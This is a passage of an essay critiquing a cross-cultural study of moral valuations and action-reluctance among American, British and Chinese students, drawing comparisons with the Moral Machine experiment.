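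This is good evidence that students in the three countries agree about broad differences, such as that a police officer matters more than a rapist, but weaker evidence that they agree about finer ones. Cohen and colleagues did not ask the Chinese or British students to rate anyone. They also grouped the dilemmas by how much the American ratings for the two options overlapped, so if Chinese students valued elderly people more than American students did, the difference could disappear in the averages.

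The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, gives some reason to expect moral differences between cultures. In it, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The preference for sparing the young over the old was weaker in many East Asian countries than in Western ones. A reluctance to intervene can't easily explain this difference, because sparing the young person sometimes required the car to swerve and sometimes to stay on course.

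Cohen and colleagues also chose their examples to avoid obvious cultural disagreement. They used general social roles because the meaning of particular individuals and objects varies between cultures. They note, for example, that a Hindu would probably value a cow more than a Christian would. They also removed members of parliament from the Chinese version because the subject was politically sensitive. These choices were sensible for testing the model, but they left out some of the cases where values are most likely to differ.

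A more basic objection is that the bias may itself be a moral value. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as a view about which mistake is worse, wrongly causing a death or wrongly allowing one. Someone who feels terrible about causing a death has a reward function that scores her own actions as well as their results. Calling her reluctance a "decision bias" assigns it to the planner, but it could just as well belong to the reward function. The model shows that the Chinese students were more reluctant to act, but doesn't rule out that their reluctance was a matter of conscience.

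Cohen and colleagues think that the shared valuations evolved, though they allow that shared learned concepts may also play a part. People can't have evolved to value astronauts specifically, and students in Britain, China and the United States may have learned similar things about astronauts and terrorists from similar news and films. The bias against acting could be learned or innate, since the experiments compared people who differed in both ancestry and upbringing. Testing students of Chinese ancestry who grew up in Britain could help to separate the two. If they started as close to the middle as other British students, then people probably learn the reluctance to act from the society around them.
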